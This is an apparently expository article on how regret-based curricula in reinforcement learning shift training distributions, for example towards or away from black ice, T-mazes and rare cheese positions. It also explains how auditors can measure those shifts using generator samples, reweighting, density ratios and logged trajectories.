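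In theory, this game can settle at a point where the teacher picks apple levels 10/13 of the time and the agent eats the banana 10/13 of the time. That agent would earn 2.79 on the true mix, only 0.21 less than the best policy. But under robust PLR, the version that trains only on replayed levels, the share of apple levels swung widely during training, and the agent had trouble settling on either fruit.

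The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps, with ten runs per method. Agents trained with Robust PLR had the lowest return. Sampling levels directly from the true distribution kept the apple's share correct, but the return levelled off at about 1.0 because the agents had trouble learning to get through the rooms. Neither method taught the agents to eat the banana consistently.

A third method, called naive grounding, used robust PLR to choose the rooms but redrew the correct fruit with the true 70% chance of an apple. Its agents learned to get through more rooms, and always ate the banana when they solved a level.

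Robust PLR did less damage when the apple's true share was 50% or 30%, further from the 77% at which the best choice changes. The size of a shift doesn't reliably predict the harm it does, because a small shift across 77% changes the best choice, while a rise from 30% to 70% does not.

### The curriculum found less ice, not more

The paper opens with the concern that a curriculum will favor icy roads because they are difficult, and so produce a driver that is too cautious in good weather. In the paper's driving experiment, however, the curriculum shifted the training mix away from icy roads.

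The agent drives a racing car and sees the track from above, but the image does not show black ice. The car can't accelerate or brake on an icy tile. For each training track, the simulator draws an ice rate from a Beta(1, 15) distribution and makes each tile icy with that probability. The average rate is 6.25%, half the tracks have a rate below 4.5%, and about one in 2,100 has a rate above 40%.

During training, a smaller fraction of the tiles the agent visited were icy with robust PLR than with plain sampling from the true distribution. The researchers think this is probably because ice-free tracks allow higher returns, so there is more return to lose on them. If a driver gets 80% of the best possible return on every track, its regret is 180 on a dry track where the best return is 900, but only 40 on an icy track where the best is 200. A curriculum that prioritizes high-regret tracks then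 selects the dry track over the icy one, even though the icy one is harder.

The fraction of visited tiles also depends on how the agent drives, since a car that slides off an icy track early visits few of its tiles, so the measurement can't show how much of the difference came from the choice of tracks. It does show that researchers can't infer the direction of a shift from the idea that curricula favour hard levels, and need to count the icy tiles the agent actually drove over.

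After 5 million training steps, the researchers tested the agents on Formula 1 tracks, again with ten runs per method. With ice at its true frequency, robust PLR averaged 543, plain sampling 581 and robust PLR with naive grounding 618. The gap between robust PLR and plain sampling could be chance. The clearest comparison is between the two versions of robust PLR, which differ only in whether the curriculum controls the ice. Their averages differ by 75, more than three times the standard error of that difference.

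### Correcting the odds while keeping the practice

Naive grounding adds little training time. The driving agents took about 24 hours to train with or without it. Developers need to know which parameters are hidden and how often each value occurs, and they need to be able to set those parameters on any level the curriculum picks.

The drawback is that the curriculum can no longer select for ice. This did no harm in the fruit game, where the hidden parameter affects only the final reward. On a racetrack, ice changes where the car goes next, and an agent that rarely drives on ice gets little practice at recovering from a skid.

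Sample-Matched PLR, or SAMPLR, lets the curriculum pick icy tracks but corrects what the agent learns from them:

1. The agent drives the chosen track in the main simulator.
2. Before each step, the algorithm copies the exact state of the car into a second simulator.
3. In the second simulator, it draws new ice for every tile the car has not yet visited, using the true distribution and the ice met so far.
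4. The agent acts, and the learning algorithm uses the reward and next state from the second simulator.

The researchers call the steps from the second simulator fictitious transitions. Suppose the curriculum picks a track with 40% ice. At the start, the second simulator makes each tile ahead icy with a probability of 1/16, the true average. If 8 of the first 20 tiles turn out to be icy, the probability rises to (1 + 8) / (16 + 20), or 25%. The agent can practise in the middle of a skid, but the road ahead is as icy as a driver who had seen those 20 tiles should expect. The agent learns from these fictitious transitions, which a recording of the main simulator alone would not contain.

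The table gives average returns on the Formula 1 tracks, with standard errors. A perfect drive would earn just under 1,000, and a car that gets almost nowhere earns a negative return because every step carries a small penalty.

| Ice on the test tracks | Plain sampling | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
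| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

SAMPLR and naive grounding did equally well on the true distribution. On tracks with 40% ice, SAMPLR earned 195 and naive grounding earned 75. Both methods gave the agent the right odds of ice, but SAMPLR's agents met more ice per tile driven than those of any other method, so the extra practice probably explains their advantage. This is good evidence that deliberately shifting the training mix towards rare dangers can help without making the agent too cautious. However, no method's agents drove well once 60% of the tiles were icy.

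Unlike naive grounding, SAMPLR also requires a simulator that can be set to an exact state in the middle of an episode and a way to calculate the probability of each hidden value from the agent's history. In this experiment, the researchers used an exact formula and a perfect copy of the simulator, so the results don't include the errors that a learned model would add. Training took 42 hours instead of 24.

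Both corrections also depend on knowing the true distribution. If developers estimate it from biased data, the correction trains the agent for the wrong distribution. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* gives the example of a skewed estimate of user demographics, which could bias the corrected policy towards some groups.

### When the curriculum stops covering the true distribution

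The theory behind SAMPLR assumes that the curriculum includes every kind of level in the true distribution at least occasionally. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows how a hidden feature can break this assumption.

The paper's example is a T-shaped maze with a goal at the end of one arm. The agent can't tell which arm it is, and earns 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly. The best it can do is guess, for an average return of 0. Regret is the gap between this return and the 1 earned by a policy that knows the correct arm, so it stays at 1.0 however long the agent trains. In ordinary mazes, where the agent could still improve, neither the reward nor the regret can exceed 0.9. A teacher that always picks the mazes with the highest regret will therefore train the agent only on T-mazes.

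Naive grounding wouldn't help here because the teacher already plays each arm half the time, which is the correct frequency. The agent still has no practice in ordinary mazes.

Beukman and colleagues ran robust PLR with exact regret scores, and the agent did train almost exclusively on T-mazes and performed poorly on ordinary mazes. In another of their games, the agent has to pull the one correct lever out of 64. The answer is visible on some levels and hidden on others, and rewards are ten times as large on the hidden levels. Guessing on a hidden level gives an average regret of about 19.7, while always failing on a visible level gives a regret of only 2. Robust PLR's agent hardly ever trained on the visible levels and failed them even though the answer was in view.

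The researchers' alternative, ReMiDi, trains on the highest-regret levels for a fixed period and then starts a new buffer. The new buffer excludes any level the agent could not distinguish from those in earlier buffers, so ordinary mazes replace the T-mazes. ReMiDi's agents always pulled the correct lever on the visible levels, and guessed as well as robust PLR's agents on the hidden ones. The method requires checking whether a trajectory could have occurred on earlier levels. The researchers could calculate this exactly in their small environments, but developers usually can't.

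Beukman and colleagues designed these games to show the problem, and they report that it has not been major in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that the usual regret estimates are inaccurate enough that the agent also trains on other levels. Even extreme shifts are not always disastrous. When the teacher could blindfold the agent, robust PLR trained it almost entirely without sight, yet the agent still solved many test mazes once it could see.

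### Rare skills suffer even when nothing is hidden

When the history reveals the level, the best possible policy doesn't depend on how often each level appears in training. But real training usually stops before reaching that policy, at one that is only nearly optimal and can still do badly on anything rare.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes that it could see in full. In most training mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, so running to the corner worked as well as running to the cheese. In a share α of the mazes the cheese was somewhere else. A mouse that learns to run to the corner shows goal misgeneralization, which means that it remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

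The mouse can always see the cheese, so the best policy is the same for every α above zero. But training may not find it. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and training stops within ε of the best average return. A policy that fails completely on a share α of the levels and is optimal on the rest loses at most α on average, so training can stop at that policy whenever α is no larger than ε. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels, a mouse that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese is at most 0.01 below the best average return. It can still fail every maze it meets after training if the cheese is never in the corner there. The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

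The researchers varied α from one level in 100,000 to one in ten and tested the agents only on the rare kind of level. With plain sampling, the mouse kept running to the corner until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a second game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on CoinRun in which 2% was enough. How much practice an agent needs on the rare levels depends on the task, and nobody could work it out from the generator's mix.

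Regret-seeking curricula mostly helped. A mouse that ignores the cheese has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere, so under these curricula the agent trains on the rare mazes with cheese elsewhere more often than the generator produces them. With robust PLR and ACCEL, the mouse learned to seek the cheese when only 1% of generated mazes were of this kind, while plain sampling needed about ten times as many. The shift does not mislead the agent, because the agent can observe everything relevant.

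The exception was a game in which the agent collects keys to open chests. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, but a few had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent trained mostly on the usual kind may go on collecting keys it doesn't need. The practical regret score, like MaxMC, relies on the best return the agent has had on the level. The agent is unlikely to get a high return by luck when chests are scarce, so the score underestimated the regret on the rare levels. As with black ice, searching for regret did not increase the share of training spent where the agent needed practice, and ACCEL with this score did worse than plain sampling.

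When the researchers replaced the estimate with the exact maximum return, computed by an algorithm that solves each level, ACCEL learned the intended goal in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was rare. Most developers have no such algorithm. In the main tests, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a rare one. In further tests where they could, ACCEL sometimes prevented the failure even when the generator never produced a rare level.

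### Mixing in real tasks

Developers can also reserve part of the training for tasks from the target distribution. *Grounded Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this for a robot that must cross cluttered ground without hitting anything. Each task has a fixed probability of coming from a set of real courses. Otherwise, a PAIRED-style teacher generates it with a network trained on those courses.

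Wang and colleagues report that the robot completed 82% of unseen courses, a success rate 6.8% higher than with an earlier automatic curriculum and 6.5% higher than with one designed by experts. These are averages over three runs, and a standard course generator stood in for the real world. The teacher also differed from the earlier one in other ways, including access to the robot's past results, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the real courses.

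A fixed share of real tasks guarantees coverage, but it doesn't restore the true odds of a hidden feature. If a fifth of the driving agent's roads came from the true mix, with 10% ice, and half of the rest were icy, 42% of all its roads would be icy. When the agent can't see the ice, careful driving is the better choice once more than a third of roads are icy, and 42% is still above that threshold.

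## When is an audit of generator samples enough, and when does it mislead?

A generator audit shows which worlds an agent could meet and how often the generator makes each kind, while a trajectory audit shows what a particular agent practised. In the simplest runs, generator samples can show both, because without a curriculum each type of level makes up the same share of training episodes as of samples, apart from chance. For example, an auditor can estimate how many training drives took place on roads without a crash barrier by counting such roads in the samples, since a barrier is visible before anyone drives.

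The samples can mislead in four ways when a curriculum picks the levels or when the auditor is asking what happens during play. The numbers in the table come from the invented examples.

| What goes wrong | In generator samples | In training | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare type becomes common | 1% of levels | 18% of episodes | Log of level draws |
| A common type nearly vanishes | 90% of levels | Close to 0% of episodes | Log of level draws |
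| A type enters only by editing | 0% of levels | Any share | Saved copies of edited levels |
| A situation appears only when the agent acts | 0.2% of the auditor's steps | 10.7% of the agent's steps | Trajectories |

### Shares that grow, shrink or start at zero

Prioritized level replay (PLR) gave type X its 18% share. A sampling rule can cause a larger change even if it uses no measurements of the agent. The training run in *Avalon-M1* drew on a pool of 2,201,439 tasks, and its sampler picked an environment first and then a task within it. Four of the 147 environments cover industry and infrastructure, and together they contain 199 tasks, less than 0.01% of the pool. If the sampler drew all environments equally often, those four would get 2.7% of the sessions, about 300 times their share of the pool. An auditor who drew tasks at random from the pool would have to check about 11,000 to expect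 to find one from those four environments.

Science and education tasks, by contrast, make up 85% of the pool but would get only 15% of sessions if all environments were equally likely.

A common type can also disappear from training almost completely. Suppose that 90% of generated roads are dry and the rest are icy, the agent has mastered the dry ones, and it trains only on replays from a buffer of 1,000 levels. If every icy road scores higher than every dry one, each new icy road replaces a dry one in the buffer. After about 10,000 fresh draws, the buffer holds only icy roads, and the agent no longer trains on dry ones. The agent still plays fresh dry roads to score them, so they can return to the buffer if it starts to fail on them, which gives some protection against forgetting. An auditor looking at generator samples would not see dry roads leave the buffer or return to it.

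Editing creates types of level that the generator's samples don't contain. Inspecting the original level is little help, because small edits can change what the agent has to do. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* shows three mazes that ACCEL edited from the same ancestor and that look similar from the agent's starting position. In one the agent can reach the goal by going up or left, in another the goal is on the left, and in the third the left path is blocked. If an auditor ran the editor without the agent, edits would accumulate at random, whereas ACCEL keeps the edited levels that score high for the current agent.

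Flaws in a task may become visible only when the agent acts. The *Avalon-M1* developers audited their environments before training, but they found many kinds of flaw only when they reviewed the agents' sessions.

### An average over the run hides its phases

Any of these errors can come and go during training. Suppose a type makes up 2% of generator samples, 20% of episodes in the first tenth of the run and none after that. Its average share of episodes is 2%, so its amplification ratio over the whole run is 1 and the generator audit looks accurate, even though the ratio was 10 in the first tenth and 0 afterwards. The early phase may matter more than its length suggests. Garcin and colleagues, for example, found that unintended levels did the most harm early in training.

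The *Avalon-M1* run changed over its 200 training steps. The time limit for a session rose from two hours to just over five, which gave the agents more time to reach the later parts of long tasks. The sampler drew more often from environments where rewards had recently been changing, whether up or down, and less often from those where progress had stopped. The developers also added many open-source environments as other groups published them during the run, so an audit before launch could not have sampled these.

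Pooling all the data would also give more weight to the later phases. Early batches had 200 groups of sessions, with each group working on one task. Later batches had up to 900 groups, so the largest would count 4.5 times as much as an early one.

### What a cap on amplification allows an auditor to conclude

Generator samples can still put a limit on training if nothing can be amplified too much. Suppose that no type's share of training episodes ever exceeds *A* times its share of the generator's output:

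$$
\text{share of training episodes} \;\le\; A \times \text{share of generator output}
$$

To show that a type stays under 1% of episodes, the auditor then has to show that it makes up less than 1%/*A* of the generator's output. If its share of that output is *q*, the probability that *n* random samples contain none of it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*q*, so finding none in about 3/*q* random samples rules out a share of *q* or more with 95% confidence.

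Without amplification, *q* is 1% and about 300 clean samples are enough. With *A* = 18, *q* is 0.056% and the auditor needs about 5,400. If one sample of the type turns up, the auditor needs about 8,500 samples in total, with no others of that type. Software may be able to check that many levels, but they are a lot for a person to read.

*A* is hard to know. The 18 in the type X example is the amplification of one type with a 1% share, and the same curriculum can amplify a rarer type more. Under those settings, a single top-ranked level in the buffer of 1,000 gets about 6% of all episodes, or 61 times its share of the buffer. Selection for the buffer can increase the amplification further. For the hairpin tracks that robust PLR amplified 35,000 times, the auditor would need 10.5 million clean samples.

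Developers can instead build a cap into the curriculum. Suppose it accepts or rejects each fresh draw, trains the agent once on each accepted level, and accepts every level with a probability of at least 1/18. It then accepts at least one draw in 18 on average. Even if it accepts every level of one type, that type's share of training is at most 18 times its share of the generator's draws. But the cap also prevents the curriculum from concentrating on a few very rare levels, and that concentration is often what makes a curriculum useful.

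A cap on episodes also does not cap steps. In the *Avalon-M1* run, about 80% of the sessions were for teams of agents and 20% for a single agent, but the teams produced around 90% of the training tokens, so a team session contributed on average more than twice as many tokens as a solo one. For a situation such as "inside the hidden room", the auditor would also need a limit on how much more time the agent spends there than the auditor did, and no such limit exists if the auditor never got in.

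### Fresh draws guarantee a minimum share

Under the original PLR of Jiang and colleagues, the agent also learns from fresh draws. Dry roads make up 90% of the generator's output, so if half of all episodes are fresh draws, at least 45% of training episodes have dry roads. At a replay rate of 95%, only 5% of episodes are fresh draws, and the minimum is 4.5%.

Robust PLR removes this guarantee, because the agent never trains on a level that scores too low to enter the buffer. Sampling by staleness doesn't help such a level, since it replays only levels that are still in the buffer. If an audit of the generator finds plenty of dry roads, that is some evidence that the agent trained on them under the original PLR, but not under robust PLR.

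Even when a sampler sets an explicit minimum for easier problems, their share can shrink before the data reaches the learning algorithm. *TRON* (2026) trains a model on 520 environments that generate visual reasoning problems at several difficulty levels. When the model reaches 80% accuracy at one level, it moves up to the next. The sampler keeps a 30% probability of mixing in easier problems to keep training from collapsing onto the hardest level reached. The model attempts each problem eight times, and the algorithm drops the problem from the update if all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong.

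Easy problems are the most likely to get eight right answers. Suppose they make up 30% of what the model attempts, and the model solves them 99% of the time and the hard ones half the time. The algorithm drops 92% of the easy problems and less than 1% of the hard ones, so easy problems make up only about 3% of what the model trains on. If the model solves easy problems 95% of the time instead, their share is about 13%. An auditor has to count the problems after filtering to check that the minimum still holds.

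### Reweighting the samples with the curriculum's log

An auditor who has a log of the curriculum's draws can correct for them without looking at any trajectories. The auditor sorts the generator samples into types and gives each sample the weight

$$
w = \frac{\text{type's share of logged episodes}}{\text{type's share of generator output}}
$$

In the type X example, 1,000 samples contain about ten of type X, which each get a weight of 18%/1% = 18. The other 990 each get a weight of 82%/99%, or about 0.83. The weighted samples have the same mix of types as the training episodes, but the auditor still has only about ten levels from which to learn about type X.

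The effective sample size is a common measure of how much information remains after weighting:

$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}
$$

The effective sample size equals the actual number of samples when all weights are the same and, as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains, drops towards 1 when one weight dominates. Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 3,920, so the 1,000 samples are equivalent to about 255 equally weighted ones.

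That figure overstates how much the samples can show about type X. Suppose an auditor looks for broken road markings and finds none in any sample. Treating the samples as 255 ordinary ones would suggest that broken markings affect at most 1.2% of training episodes. But only ten of the samples are of type X, so up to 26% of type X levels could have the fault, and those levels would make up 4.7% of training episodes.

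The effective sample size formula ignores which quantity the auditor wants to estimate, and *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) notes that this can introduce a substantial error. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for correcting biased survey samples, states that the formula assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome. A fault that occurs only on type X breaks that assumption, because type X levels have all the large weights. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) argues that the formula's derivation needs too many assumptions for it to count even as a reasonable approximation. An auditor should at least report how many samples of each important type the estimate is based on.

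The better solution is to inspect more of the rare type. With 180 samples of type X and 820 others, the mix matches training and every sample has the same weight. If the generator can't produce type X on request, it has to make about 18,000 levels to get 180 of that type, but software can discard the surplus, so the auditor still inspects only 1,000. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* gives a more extreme example, the part of a bell curve more than five standard deviations above the mean. Only about three in ten million ordinary samples fall in that region, but every sample does when the sampling distribution is designed for it.

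Reweighting corrects only for the types the auditor has defined. If the curriculum selects icy roads with sharp bends more often, weighting by ice alone gives the right share of icy roads but too few sharp bends. Reweighting also can't recover a type that only editing produces, since there is no sample to weight. If the log identifies each level exactly, the auditor may be able to rebuild the levels the agent played instead of reweighting.

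### Why correcting for the agent's behaviour is harder

Even with the right mix of levels, the auditor's test drives show how the auditor drives. In principle, weights can correct for this too. If the agent is 1.1 times as likely as the auditor to choose the action taken at a certain step, that step contributes a factor of 1.1. The weight of a whole trajectory is the product of these factors:

$$
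W = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{agent}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{auditor}}(a_t \mid s_t)}
$$

Nothing else is needed, because the world responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it. But the ratios multiply, so a ratio of 1.1 at every step becomes about 13,800 after 100 steps, and one test drive can outweigh thousands of others. For a language-model agent, each token is a step, and a ratio of 1.001 per token becomes about 22,000 after 10,000 tokens.

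The more the two policies differ, the sooner the method fails. Suppose each step offers two actions and the auditor picks each half the time. If the agent picks one of them 55% of the time, then after 100 steps the auditor's trajectories are as informative as 37% as many of the agent's. After 1,000 steps, it takes about 21,000 of the auditor's trajectories to match one of the agent's. If the agent picks that action 80% of the time, it takes more than 20 trillion to match one after only 100 steps.

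Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, named the problem and proposed a way around it. They give weights to situations instead of whole trajectories. The weight of a situation is a density ratio, the agent's share of steps there divided by the auditor's:

$$
\omega(s) = \frac{d_{\text{agent}}(s)}{d_{\text{auditor}}(s)}
$$

A ring of states illustrates the advantage. One policy usually moves clockwise, and the other moves anticlockwise with the same probability. Their trajectories look very different, and the variance of the product of ratios grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Yet each policy visits all states equally often, so the density ratio is 1 everywhere.

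### How density-ratio estimators work

The auditor doesn't know the agent's share of steps in each situation, which is what the audit is meant to measure. Liu and colleagues estimate the ratio of the agent's share to the auditor's from a consistency condition. Suppose the agent is at a junction three times as often as the auditor and is twice as likely to turn left there. If the left turn is the only way into a side street, the agent must arrive in that street six times as often as the auditor. If there are several ways in, the side street's ratio is the average of these products over the auditor's arrivals.

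The estimator searches for ratios that satisfy this condition everywhere. A second function looks for situations where the condition fails, and the estimator adjusts the ratios until that function can no longer find large violations. The method needs the auditor's recordings and the probabilities that the agent would assign to the recorded actions, but no recordings of the agent.

Researchers developed these methods mainly to estimate how much reward a policy would earn. An auditor can also use them to estimate how often a situation occurs, by substituting a reward of 1 in that situation and 0 elsewhere. The average reward per step is then the situation's share of steps.

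Newer methods find the ratios differently. The one in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) needs a sample of starting states and a set of recorded steps, each with the state that followed. It first estimates how the starting states differ from the recorded ones, and how the recorded states would change if the agent chose the next action. One way is to train a classifier to tell two samples apart and convert its confidence into a ratio. The method then applies the one-step estimate repeatedly to work out where the agent would go over many steps.

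All these methods require the auditor to have visited the states the agent visits. The main theorem of Liu and colleagues assumes that the recorded policy has a nonzero probability of visiting every state. In the hidden-room example, the room has a density ratio of about 54, but the auditor enters it only once in 1,000 episodes on average. An estimate of what happens inside would rest on that single visit, however many steps it lasted. If the auditor never entered, reweighting could not make up for the missing data.

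When the two policies have little overlap, researchers often cap the largest ratios to keep the estimate stable, as *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. In this kind of audit, the cap removes much of what the auditor is looking for. A cap of 10 would lower the estimated share of steps in the hidden room from 10.7% to about 2%.

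The estimate also depends on which functions the auditor allows for the ratio. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that these methods need different assumptions from methods that learn only a value function. If the true ratio jumps at the door of the hidden room but the allowed functions change only gradually, the estimate will be wrong on both sides of the door.

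An auditor who has a saved copy of the agent and a working simulator can avoid most of these problems by letting the agent play the sampled levels. Density-ratio estimation is more useful when new episodes are expensive or risky, or when the auditor must use one set of recordings for many versions of the agent. Each version needs its own ratios because its policy is different.

### What generator audits do best

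Developers can audit a generator before training, when they can still fix a fault without discarding any of the agent's experience. The audit can also cover worlds that one agent never reached but a later one might. The *Avalon-M1* run used 30,509 distinct tasks, or 1.4% of its pool. Its trajectories contain no direct evidence about the other 98.6%, and a longer run or a different curriculum could draw on any of those tasks.

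Reading the generator's rules can also show that something is impossible, which no number of samples can do. The car-racing generator in Jiang and colleagues' experiments draws each track as a smooth curve through at most 12 control points. The Formula 1 circuits used for testing need more points than that, so none of them could have appeared in training. Replay can't add what the generator can't make, and the researchers stress that replay methods depend completely on the quality of the levels they receive. If the training method also edits levels, the auditor has to read the editor's rules as well.

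Auditors can also plan for a curriculum whose choices they don't yet know by inspecting about 300 levels of each type instead of taking one large random sample. If they find no cases of a certain fault, they can say with 95% confidence that it affects less than 1% of the levels of any one type. With ten types, they need about 530 levels of each to have 95% confidence in all ten bounds at once. If all ten bounds hold, the fault affects less than 1% of training episodes however the curriculum mixes the types, provided that it picks levels at random within each type. PLR doesn't pick at random within a type, because it scores levels individually. If the fault itself raises a level's score, as a collapsed bridge does when the agent keeps expecting to cross it, PLR will favour the faulty levels within their type.

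## How can the trajectories an agent trained on be audited?

A trajectory audit inspects episodes used to update the agent, so it can measure the training distribution directly. But it can only use what the training run saved, so developers have to decide what to record before training starts.

### What to record for each episode

| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Version of the generator, and of the editor if there is one | Rebuild the level with the right code |
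| Seed, prompt or starting state | Identify the level and count how often the agent played it |
| Fresh draw, replay or edit | Separate the curriculum's choices from the generator's |
| The level's score at the time of the draw | Check why the curriculum picked it |
| Policy checkpoint | Run the same version of the agent again |
| Length of the episode, and how it ended | Convert shares of episodes into shares of steps |
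| Which steps the algorithm used for learning | Leave out experience that never changed the agent |

Prioritized level replay (PLR) overwrites a level's score after every episode, so the log has to include the earlier scores. The safest record of an edited level is a saved copy.

Auditing an episode may require more than one policy checkpoint. In the *Avalon-M1* run, sessions in progress resumed with the updated policy, so a session could start under one version and finish under a later one. An auditor of such a run needs to know which policy version chose each action. The training server stored the exact text tokens the agent produced and the probability the policy gave to each. An auditor can check that a saved checkpoint is the right one by running it on the same history and comparing its probabilities with the stored ones.

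Auditors also need a record of whether the algorithm used each step. *Avalon-M1* trained on groups of 16 sessions and, for most environments, dropped any group whose sessions all earned the same reward. In the remaining sessions, the algorithm learned only from tokens the agents wrote, not from prompts, tool results or incoming messages. It also skipped an agent's tokens when a short phrase repeated at least 20 times over 300 or more tokens. An auditor who searched the full transcripts for agents stuck in loops would therefore find many cases that the algorithm had excluded from learning.

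The full transcript can also differ from what was in the agent's context. When an agent's context in that run reached 114,688 tokens, a summary of at most 12,000 tokens replaced the older part. To find out why the agent failed to follow an instruction, an auditor needs both the summary and the original text.

Counters that software computes during a run are convenient but can be wrong, for example when the software retries after an error. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) keeps both the counters and the complete record of messages and tool calls, and treats the record as correct when the two differ.

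### When a seed and a list of actions can rebuild an episode

If a simulator is deterministic, the same starting point and the same actions always lead to the same episode. An auditor can then regenerate every frame from a log of only the level's settings and the agent's actions. *Reliable validation of Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2022) calls such a log a minimal trace and finds that it can be up to 10,000 times smaller than a full recording. Every environment tested reproduced its episodes except BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot.

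In physical simulations, a seed may not restore the starting point exactly. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a set of household tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, stores both the seed and a snapshot of the simulator at the moment the human operator takes control. In one demonstration of moving a plate, 20 replays from the snapshot were identical. When the researchers restarted from the seed alone, the robot's joints began a millionth of a radian out of place. The plate followed the same path until the gripper touched it, but its final position was off by up to 0.73 mm. That error doesn't matter when checking whether the plate moved, but it could when checking whether the robot barely held on to it.

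Learned world models are harder to replay. *Motion Without State* (2026) tested nine models that turn an image into video. With the same seed, four of the six open-weight models reproduced every frame exactly, and a fifth did so in 33 of 36 reruns. The closed models, which the researchers could access only through the providers' servers, ignored the seed or failed to reproduce their videos.

Even a model that the developers run themselves may give different results on other hardware. *Action Forcing* (2026) ran the same weights and seeds on two kinds of graphics processor. The first chunks of video were nearly the same, but by the eighth chunk the difference in average pixel value was about 30 times as large. If the auditor's video drifts like this, the logged actions no longer fit the scene, so developers have to store the frames the agent saw.

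Some systems combine exact rules with generated images. In *State World Models* (2026), program code determines what happens in the world and a video model renders it, but a second model reads the resulting images and can change the world's state. Repeating an episode therefore requires the rules, the actions, the second model's stored readings, and the changes the system accepted.

The problem also affects language models that write environments. The provider used in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) did not return the same output for the same seed. Saving the prompt is therefore not enough to recover the level, but saving the finished code is easy and avoids the problem.

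### What it costs to keep everything

Images take up most of the storage. The world model that Güzel and colleagues trained uses colour frames of 64 by 64 pixels, which take 12,288 bytes each uncompressed. Storing the frames from their 5 million training steps would take about 61 GB per run, while the actions would take 5 MB at one byte each. At 1,280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames per second, an hour of uncompressed video takes about 239 GB. Video compression reduces this greatly, but may blur the small details an auditor is looking for.

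Text takes much less storage. A context of 131,072 tokens, the maximum in the *Avalon-M1* run, takes about 1 MB at 4 bytes for each token and 4 for its probability.

Developers who can't store every frame can keep the short records for every episode and full recordings of a random sample. They have to choose that sample during training, before they delete the rest.

### Levels, episodes, steps or weight in the update

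An audit can count four things, and the results can differ widely. Suppose a PLR buffer contains 1,000 levels and ten of them are icy roads. As in the type X example, these ten make up 18% of training episodes. Icy episodes last 60 steps because the agent crashes, and other episodes last 100, so icy roads account for 12% of steps.

Some steps also change the agent more than others. In the algorithms discussed here, a step's effect on the policy grows with the size of its advantage, which estimates how much better or worse the episode went than the agent predicted. Suppose that size averages 0.4 on icy roads, where the agent often doesn't know whether it will crash, and 0.05 on roads it has mastered. If steps are weighted by the size of their advantage, icy roads make up more than half of the training signal.

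| What the auditor counts | Share for icy roads |
|---|---|
| Levels in the buffer | 1% |
| Episodes | 18% |
| Steps | 12% |
| Steps weighted by the size of the advantage | 51% |

Faults in the levels, such as a bridge with no road leading to it, are best measured by counting levels. Counting episodes shows what the curriculum favoured. The training distribution is a share of steps, so any comparison with it must count steps. Of the four counts, the weighted count is the closest to what influenced learning, but it is only a rough guide because opposing effects can cancel out. Algorithms may also adjust the weights. The main algorithm in *Avalon-M1* gives a token more weight, up to a factor of five, if the policy has become more likely to produce it since the session.

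The unit an auditor labels can differ from the unit they count. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) notes that a tool failure is visible in a single call, but an inconsistency may be visible only over a whole conversation. An agent may refuse a task at first and complete it later. An auditor might therefore need to read complete episodes, mark where the behaviour starts and stops, and report its share of steps.

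### Sampling the most-replayed levels more heavily

Dubois and colleagues recommend reading unusual transcripts, such as those that hit a token limit or succeeded suspiciously fast. This is a good way to find problems, but it doesn't show how common they are. To estimate that, the auditor needs a random sample in which every training episode had a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

The auditor first divides the run into phases, then groups the episodes in each phase by how often the agent played the level. A fault in a level that the agent played 200 times affects 200 episodes, and the curriculum may have picked the level because of the fault.

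Suppose one phase has 100,000 episodes, and the auditor can check only 1,000. The auditor takes 600 from the most-replayed levels and uses a model as a judge to flag episodes where the car gets stuck against the kerb.

| Times the agent played each level | Levels | Episodes | Episodes sampled | Episodes each one stands for | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 600 | 33.3 | 114 (19%) |
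| 10 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 200 | 150 | 8 (4%) |
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 200 | 250 | 4 (2%) |

The judge flagged 126 of the 1,000 sampled episodes, or 12.6%. This is too high an estimate for the phase, because the sample contains too many episodes from the levels where the car gets stuck most. The correction is to divide each episode by its inclusion probability, which is the chance that it had of entering the sample. For the most-replayed levels this is 600/20,000, or 3%, so each sampled episode stands for 33.3. The corrected rate is

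$$
\frac{114\times 33.3 + 8\times 150 + 4\times 250}{100{,}000} = \frac{6{,}000}{100{,}000} = 6\%
$$

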